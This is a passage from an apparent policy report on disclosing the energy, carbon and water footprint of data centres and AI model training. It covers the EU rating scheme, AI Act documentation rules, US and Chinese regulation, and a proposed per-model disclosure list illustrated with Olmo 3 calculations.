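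AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German industry association Bitkom have cited the EU clause to argue that Germany should treat site data as a business secret.

### The A-to-G label

The European Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September 2026 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). A database will generate an electronic label for each site from the figures the operator reports, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. The European Parliament and the member states had until about 21 November to object. If neither objected or extended the deadline, the scheme takes effect 20 days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal.

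Only PUE and WUE receive grades. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* gives the top and bottom grades in the adopted text:

| Grade | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or lower | 0.1 or lower |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

In the March draft, a B rating covered PUEs up to 1.25 and a C rating those up to 1.35, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). EU operators reported an average PUE of 1.36, which would be just too high for a C.

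The PUE grades are narrow enough for estimating carbon emissions. A reader who assumed a PUE of 1.20 for a site graded B would be wrong by at most about 4%. A G for water is much less informative, because it covers both a site using 1.1 litres per kWh and one using 2.5.

The label also shows the site's location, size category, energy sources, flexibility towards the grid and readiness to supply waste heat. The location is especially useful because readers can use it to look up the grid's average carbon intensity and off-site water factor, which the grades don't include. Two sites with an A for both energy and water can have very different emissions. At a PUE of 1.15, the reference job would emit about 13 tonnes in northernmost Sweden, but 260 tonnes in Poland even at the lowest carbon intensity the Polish grid reached in 2024.

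According to *EU to require data centres to disclose energy and water efficiency* (Abnett, 2026), the scheme sets no limits on energy or water use and does not make data centres disclose their total power use. The Commission has the total because operators report it to the database, but residents would see only the ratios and a size category.

Abnett also reports that data centres will have to disclose how their water use relates to local water stress. CircleID describes a more general requirement. A document accompanying the label must explain the effects of climate, site size and age, the trade-off between PUE and WUE, and why water efficiency matters more in some areas than others. The March draft likewise proposed a document to put the figures in context. Readers may therefore get general guidance on water stress rather than a measurement for each site.

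### How the measurements work

The location of the server meter can change a site's grade. In July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft that required operators to measure server electricity at the rack instead of upstream at the power distribution unit. This should make PUE values slightly worse, because losses between the distribution unit and the rack would no longer count as server electricity. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) instead expects the change to improve PUE values.

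The July draft also allowed operators to leave out the electricity they use to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse. A data centre that supplies a district heating network would otherwise get a worse PUE for doing so.

The label's WUE measures the water a site takes in, not the water it consumes. A typical large site consumes about three-quarters of the water it takes in, so one that consumes 0.8 litres per kWh would take in about 1.07 and receive a G. The 2026 drafts also replaced "potable water" with "freshwater" in the reporting rules, which, according to Linklaters, adds sources such as rivers and groundwater. Operators that previously counted only drinking water may therefore get a worse grade.

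According to CircleID, Microsoft lobbied for easier water grades, proposing in July that the best grade go to sites using less than 0.3 litres per kWh and the worst to those using more than 2.0. Microsoft's company average of 0.27 would have earned the best grade on that scale but misses it on the adopted one. A site that removes nearly all its heat by evaporation uses around 1.5 litres per kWh, which would have avoided the worst grade under Microsoft's proposal but falls well within it on the adopted scale.

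Industry groups object that the scheme ignores climate. In *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the trade association CCIA Europe complains that data centres in Finland and southern Spain have to meet the same criteria, and that the explanation of local weather doesn't change the grade. It also warns that trying to get a better water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more energy.

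The Nevada comparison in the section on cooling suggests this is a real risk. If an operator there gave up evaporative cooling, its PUE could rise from 1.10 to between 1.17 and 1.21, lowering its energy grade from A to B, while its water grade could rise from G to A. The label would look better overall, even though carbon emissions would rise by 6% to 10% and power plants would consume more water. The scheme doesn't restrict evaporative cooling, contrary to CCIA Europe's claim, and an operator can accept a poor water grade where water is plentiful.

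Mereu warns that the energy-source indicators accept certificates matched to electricity use only over the year. These certificates can raise the renewable energy figure on the label, but not the grades, which depend only on PUE and WUE. The July draft accepted certificates from any electricity market zone connected to the data centre's own and did not require them to match the time of use. It also had a stricter indicator for new clean capacity, which did require this. If the adopted text keeps both indicators, the stricter one is better evidence of what a company has added to the grid.

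Nuclear power appears separately, under a new low-emission energy factor. CCIA Europe says the factor leaves out other carbon-free sources, including geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and power from batteries. The complaint about geothermal energy is surprising because EU law already classes it as renewable.

### Limits the EU may add

The Commission is also considering minimum standards, which operators would have to meet. According to Mereu, the options under consultation are:

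| Measure | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| PUE, existing sites | Below 1.5 by 2030 |
| PUE, new sites | Below 1.3 in the design and below 1.4 within three years of opening |
| WUE | At most 0.4 L/kWh by 2030 |
| Renewable energy | 100% by 2030 |

The PUE limits for design and operation differ to allow for new buildings that are still partly empty. The water limit would rule out cooling towers that run all year, but a site that evaporates water only in hot weather could meet it. Annual certificates might satisfy the renewable requirement.

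The Commission plans to propose these standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Mereu expects them to become binding in that quarter, but the Parliament and the member states would first have to agree on a law. The consultation is open until 14 December 2026. A supporting study that began in early 2026 will take 24 months, so it may finish after the proposal appears.

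DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposes minimum standards for now because operators have not yet reported enough reliable data to set them. Only about a third of eligible sites reported figures in the first round, so this is a fair objection to setting exact thresholds now. But operators control whether the data improves, so it is a weak reason to wait indefinitely.

### What the AI Act requires from model developers

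Since August 2025, a separate EU law, the AI Act, has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation for each new model. The documentation must include the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A company that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources, but such estimates can be inaccurate, especially if they rely on the chips' rated power.

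The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Its documentation form has fields for the amount of computation, the training energy in megawatt-hours and the methods used to obtain both figures. For everyday use of the model, it has a field for the computation needed for a benchmark task but none for the electricity.

Companies give this information on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities. Businesses that build products on a model receive other documentation, which doesn't have to include energy use. The public gets a summary of the training data but nothing on compute or energy use. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk".

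The AI Act doesn't require developers to report carbon emissions, water consumption, PUE or training location, and the Energy Efficiency Directive doesn't require operators to report which models they trained. Even an official with access to both sets of records therefore could not reliably match a model to a site.

| Information | Who receives it under EU law | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
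| Training compute and energy | AI Office or national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| A site's PUE and WUE | Commission and member state | Grades, from August 2027 |
| A site's total electricity and water use | Commission and member state | National and EU-wide figures |
| Where a model was trained | Nobody | Nothing |

The two laws also cover different places. The AI Act applies to models supplied in the EU even if the developer trained them elsewhere, while the reporting rules and label apply only to data centres inside the EU. European officials could ask for the energy figure for a model trained in the United States, but the database would have no PUE or WUE for the data centre where it was trained.

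### Rules in the United States and China

No US federal law requires data centres to publish their PUE or WUE, or requires developers to publish how much energy they use to train a model. A 2024 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have led to a federal study and a voluntary reporting system, but Congress did not pass it. AlgorithmWatch notes that Democratic senators have since demanded electricity figures from data centres, and that dozens of investors have called for water and energy data from individual sites.

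Some state rules require partial disclosure. Virginia introduced water reporting for data centres in 2026. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking a new connection of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. This information helps grid planners but doesn't give the public a site's annual electricity use.

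California requires companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, with the first reports due in 2026. The reports give company-wide totals, so they can't show the impact of a single site or model. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use to their water suppliers.

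China relies more on limits. A national standard that took effect in November 2022 sets a maximum PUE of 1.5 and reserves its top grade for data centres at 1.2 or below. Under a 2024 government plan, new large data centres were to reach 1.25 by the end of 2025, or 1.2 in the country's designated computing hubs. New sites in those hubs were also to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. This renewable target affects carbon emissions more than the PUE limits do. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts emissions by 20%, while replacing 80% of a coal-fired supply with wind or solar cuts them by nearly 80%.

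## Why publish site factors alongside training compute

Developers who disclose anything about the resources used to train a model usually give GPU-hours or floating-point operations. Neither figure is a good guide to carbon emissions or water use. Developers already know the region where they trained the model, and naming it would remove most of the uncertainty.

### What a million GPU-hours leaves open

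Suppose a developer reports that a model took one million H100 GPU-hours to train and adds nothing else, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. An outsider then has to guess how much electricity the servers used per GPU-hour, as well as the site's PUE, WUE, carbon intensity and off-site water factor. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, treat 1.05 to 1.40 as the plausible range of PUE for data centres that run leading AI models. Real training jobs and sites supply the other ranges:

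| Quantity | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server electricity per GPU-hour | 0.7 kWh | 1.2 kWh | Olmo 3: 32B Instruct post-training and 32B mid-training |
| PUE | 1.05 | 1.40 | Garland and Heneghan |
| Carbon intensity | 0.006 kg/kWh | 0.7 kg/kWh | Nordic grids and India |
| WUE | 0 | 1.9 L/kWh | Microsoft's projections for India and Indonesia |
| Off-site water factor | 1.29 L/kWh | 9.50 L/kWh | Texas and Washington |

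The electricity range assumes that the chips do a reasonable amount of work. A reserved but idle H100 draws only 72.5 watts, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), so a badly managed job could use less than 0.7 kWh per GPU-hour. Use is unlikely to go much above 1.2 kWh, since the most demanding job that Newkirk and colleagues studied used about 1.1 kWh, including network switches and other shared equipment.

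Combining all the low values, and then all the high ones, gives the limits:

Lowest carbon = 1,000,000 × 0.7 × 1.05 × 0.006 = 4,400 kg, or 4.4 tonnes

Highest carbon = 1,000,000 × 1.2 × 1.40 × 0.7 = 1,176,000 kg, or 1,176 tonnes

Lowest water = 1,000,000 × 0.7 × (0 + 1.05 × 1.29) = 0.9 million litres

Highest water = 1,000,000 × 1.2 × (1.9 + 1.40 × 9.50) = 18.2 million litres

The same published compute figure is therefore compatible with a 267-fold range of carbon emissions and a 19-fold range of water consumption. Few real sites would come close to either end of these ranges, because that would take an extreme value for every factor at once, but an outsider who has only the compute figure can't rule out the extremes.

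Suppose the developer then reveals more facts, one at a time, and the run turns out to match the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in Texas.

| What the outsider knows | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours only | 4–1,176 | 0.9–18.2 |
| And the location | 244–558 | 0.9–4.4 |
| And the WUE | 244–558 | 0.9–2.2 |
| And the server electricity | 394–525 | 1.5–2.0 |
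| And the PUE | 450 | 1.7 |

Knowing the location narrows both ranges far more than any other fact, because the outsider can then look up the grid's carbon intensity and off-site water factor. The carbon range shrinks from 267-fold to 2.3-fold, and the water range from 19-fold to less than fivefold. If the developer had revealed only the PUE, the carbon range would be 200-fold, and with only the server electricity it would be 156-fold. The water range would be 11-fold with only the server electricity and 17-fold with only the WUE.

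The conclusion doesn't depend on the very clean Nordic grids, though they do widen the carbon range. If France's 0.057 kg/kWh were the lowest carbon intensity, the range would be 28-fold without knowing the location, and knowing it would still cut the range to 2.3-fold. The main exception is a site that generates its own electricity, where the grid average could be badly wrong.

Researchers who estimate the impact of other companies' models face this kind of uncertainty. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the carbon emissions from training GPT-4 at between 4,240 and 18,870 tonnes. They estimate that training the largest Llama 3.1 model consumed 40 to 88 million litres of water. The water estimate uses average factors rather than those of a particular site, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

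### A minimum disclosure

To let an outsider recalculate a training run's carbon and water figures, a developer would need to publish:

1. Measured server electricity, with development runs listed separately from the final ones.
2. The site and the dates of the work.
3. The PUE and WUE for those dates, including where the server meter sits and whether the WUE counts withdrawal or consumption.
4. The type of cooling and the source of the water.
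5. Location-based and market-based carbon emissions, with the carbon intensities behind them.
6. Any electricity generated on site, and the fuel.
7. The off-site water factor, and whether it includes evaporation from reservoirs.

The dates of a training run matter because annual averages can be a poor guide to conditions during it. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 for large AI data centres at peak operation, well above the annual averages that the biggest operators publish.

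Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 show why the details of the calculation matter too. According to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), Meta reports location-based training emissions of 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes for the three model sizes, but doesn't say whether its carbon factors cover only burning fuel or the full life cycle. On a grid that runs mainly on fossil fuels, that choice changes the result by about a fifth. The figures also leave out development. If Meta experimented as much for each final run as the Olmo 3 team did, the totals including development would be about five times as high.

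Olmo 3 comes closest, among the models discussed here, to having everything on the list published. The table covers its final runs and development in Texas, using figures published by Morrison and colleagues.

| Item | Olmo 3 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Server electricity | 1.6 GWh for final runs, 6.9 GWh for development | Measurements of anything except the GPUs |
| Site | Jupiter cluster, Texas | Nothing |
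| Dates | Not given | Start and end of each stage |
| PUE | 1.2 | A value for the dates of the work |
| WUE | 0 | Nothing, if the loop never needs refilling |
| Cooling | Closed loop without evaporation | Nothing |
| Water source | Not given | Matters little at a WUE of 0 |
| Location-based carbon | 647 tonnes for final runs, 2,757 for development | Whether 0.332 kg/kWh is a life-cycle value |
| Market-based carbon | Not given | Any clean-energy contracts |
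| On-site generation | Not given | Whether there is any, and the fuel |
| Off-site water factor | 1.29 L/kWh | The treatment of reservoirs |

Even with these gaps, the disclosure makes estimates of the environmental impact much more precise. Pretraining the 32B model took 1.05 million GPU-hours. From that number alone, an outsider could estimate only that pretraining emitted between 5 and 1,235 tonnes of carbon and consumed between 1 and 19 million litres of water. Using Morrison and colleagues' site factors, the estimates are 472 tonnes and 1.8 million litres.

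Most of the missing items would change those results only slightly. If the true PUE were 1.1, both would fall by 8%. On-site generation could matter more, since simple gas turbines at 570 g/kWh would raise the carbon figure by 72%. That seems unlikely here, because the team got its carbon intensity from the data centre company and the local electricity utility. The larger problem is the data generation on Frontier, which needs its own table with factors for Tennessee.

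### Who is asking for disclosure

Morrison and colleagues make the request closest to this list. They want developers to report PUE, WUE, cooling type and power sources alongside compute, and to break down the environmental impact by training stage. A developer that can't account for all its experiments should at least publish a multiplier, such as development having five times the impact of the final run. They also want GPU makers to publish the impact of manufacturing, which neither developers nor data centre operators can measure.

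Li and colleagues focus on water. Many model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, report carbon emissions but not water. Li and colleagues want model cards or cloud companies' dashboards to include it, and off-site water to become a standard part of reporting. They also suggest telling users how water-efficient a service is at any given moment, so that those who care could choose a better time or data centre.

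Onitiu and colleagues ask data centre operators and the European Commission for a breakdown of every water source a site uses and for separate WUE values that reflect seasonal demand. They also want operators to explain why they did or did not choose cooling that uses less water. These disclosures would describe buildings, so on their own they wouldn't show the impact of any particular model.

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov, Hacker and Luccioni, 2026) compares the rules in eleven jurisdictions and finds that most apply to data centres rather than models. None requires companies to publish where their models run. The paper proposes that the EU amend the AI Act so that developers must publish the energy and water their models use in everyday service. Developers would also have to name the computing region that serves users in each part of the world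 and say whether it runs on the local grid or its own power source.

They also want yearly totals for energy, carbon and water for each major AI service, along with the number of queries and how much energy use varies between them. This variation matters because, in Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the most energy-intensive 10% of requests account for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a "typical" figure by the number of prompts would underestimate a university's current use by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one visible prompt can set off several hidden calls to the model. These disclosures would cover everyday use rather than training, but they require largely the same site information.

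### Compute thresholds

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring developers to disclose the energy used for pretraining above 10²³ FLOP. That threshold would exempt most small experiments but would cover some modest models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The proposal also includes quarterly reports on electricity, carbon and PUE for services that handle more than 10 million queries a day.

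Compute thresholds in AI law serve a different purpose, identifying models that may be especially capable. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model is equally capable whether it is trained in Sweden or India, even though training it in India may emit 140 times as much carbon. Publishing site factors therefore wouldn't interfere with these thresholds or give a reason to change them.

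Compute is also a poor guide to environmental impact. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 94,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 30% utilisation. At the Indian site from the earlier comparison, it would emit about 106 tonnes, while a run ten times as large at the Swedish site would emit 7. A compute threshold is still a practical way to decide who has to report, because developers can calculate their training compute from their own logs.

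### Commercial secrecy and site security

Developers may object that energy figures would help their competitors. Ebert and colleagues reply that a competitor couldn't infer the hardware or software from these figures, because energy consumption depends on too many undisclosed details, including the model's design, how the operator groups requests and how efficient the cooling is. They conclude that trade secret protection doesn't apply.

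A company that keeps its training compute secret would reveal some information about it by publishing how much electricity a training run used. A competitor who knew that a run on H100s used 1.13 GWh of server electricity could estimate that it took 0.9 to 1.6 million GPU-hours. Assuming 15% to 35% utilisation, the competitor could then estimate the amount of computation to within a factor of about four.

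The objection is much weaker when the developer has already published its compute, because PUE, WUE and carbon intensity describe a building and a grid, and publishing them discloses nothing further about the model. A developer that wants to keep its electricity use private could still publish its carbon and water per kWh of server electricity, which are 0.398 kg and 1.55 litres for the Olmo 3 cluster. A policy paper on the website of the Bundesumweltministerium, Germany's environment ministry, accepts that disclosure may cause some competitive disadvantage but argues that the need for environmental data outweighs it.

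Security is a reasonable concern if disclosure would link a valuable model to a particular building. Ebert and colleagues ask only for the computing region, such as Amazon's "us-east-1" in Virginia. The region is enough to identify the grid, which accounts for most of the narrowing in impact estimates, but it is less useful for judging water stress, which can vary between neighbouring counties. The buildings are seldom secret. Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres, compiled from satellite images and permits, listing their computing capacity and power use. A developer could also wait until training has finished before naming the site.

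### Shared buildings and uncertain water factors

Many data centres run AI alongside other work, and Onitiu and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell how much of a site's computing is AI. Operators often can't or won't say either. A per-model figure doesn't require that information, because a large training run normally uses dedicated chips. The developer can measure the electricity those servers use and multiply it by the site's PUE.

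Everyday use is harder to separate, because many customers share the same machines and some are kept idle for busy periods. Garland and Heneghan add 31% to the electricity of the active servers to allow for uneven demand, networks and spare capacity. Parts of that allowance are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from a real provider. Leaving it out would still cause a much smaller error than guessing the wrong grid.

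Uncertainty about off-site water is a better reason for caution. Published averages for US electricity range from 3.14 to 4.35 litres per kWh, and how a study counts reservoirs can change a hydropower region's water factor by a large multiple. A developer could therefore publish a precise-looking number of litres that another researcher would reject.

Publishing the electricity use and the water factor along with the result largely solves this problem. Olmo 3's final runs used 1.95 GWh of facility electricity, which at 1.29 litres per kWh gives 2.5 million litres of water. Anyone who prefers the higher US average can multiply by 4.35 and get 8.5 million. Without the electricity figure, readers could not recalculate the total using a different factor.

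### Large sites and small developers

Onitiu and colleagues' criticism that efficiency ratios make large sites look better than they are also applies to the PUE and WUE on the list. To counter this, the list puts electricity use first, so readers see the size of the run as well as the efficiency of the building.

Publishing both PUE and WUE also helps, because large sites don't necessarily do well on both. EU data centres average a WUE of 0.58 litres per kWh, and a technical report that Onitiu and colleagues cite suggests that large facilities with greater water needs may be raising that average. The same sites tend to have the lowest PUEs.

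Measuring everything on the list could be a burden for a university or a small company. A team that rents chips has no access to the building's meters and depends on the cloud company for the PUE and WUE. Raza and colleagues therefore propose a shorter, voluntary form that covers the type and number of chips, the training time, the estimation method, the carbon intensity or region, and the water use. Free software can fill in much of it. If there is no water data, the team could use a regional average and label it as such. Even this short form would provide most of the benefit, since the GPU-hours are on the team's bill and the team usually chose the region.

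Raza and colleagues worry that exempting small jobs would hide a large total, because developers keep adapting open models. They describe 146 known adaptations of Llama 3, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and estimate that adaptations used 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the 7.7 million GPU-hours behind the original models. That estimate is inconsistent with the known cases, because even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 adaptations would take 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original training. Reaching half would take at least 7,700 adaptations. There may be that many unrecorded ones, but the known cases suggest that exempting small jobs would leave out very little computing.

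### Facility totals or per-model figures

The most serious objection is that per-model figures distract from the totals. The whole Olmo 3 project used 12.3 GWh, about 0.006% of the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate US data centres used in 2024. Final training runs are also a small part of AI companies' computing. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. A town deciding whether its water supply can support a new data centre needs to know the site's total demand, including the summer peak, and has little use for the footprint of one model.

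Facility totals matter more to residents, utilities and grid planners, but they don't help someone choose between models or a developer choose where to train one. Ebert and colleagues note that a site running efficient search software and a site running power-hungry reasoning models could report identical emissions. A developer comparing Texas with Sweden needs carbon and water per kWh, which can't be calculated from the totals unless the operator also publishes how much electricity its servers used.

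An operator that publishes PUE and WUE can also publish the totals that residents need, because it must measure the site's total electricity, server electricity and water use to calculate those ratios.
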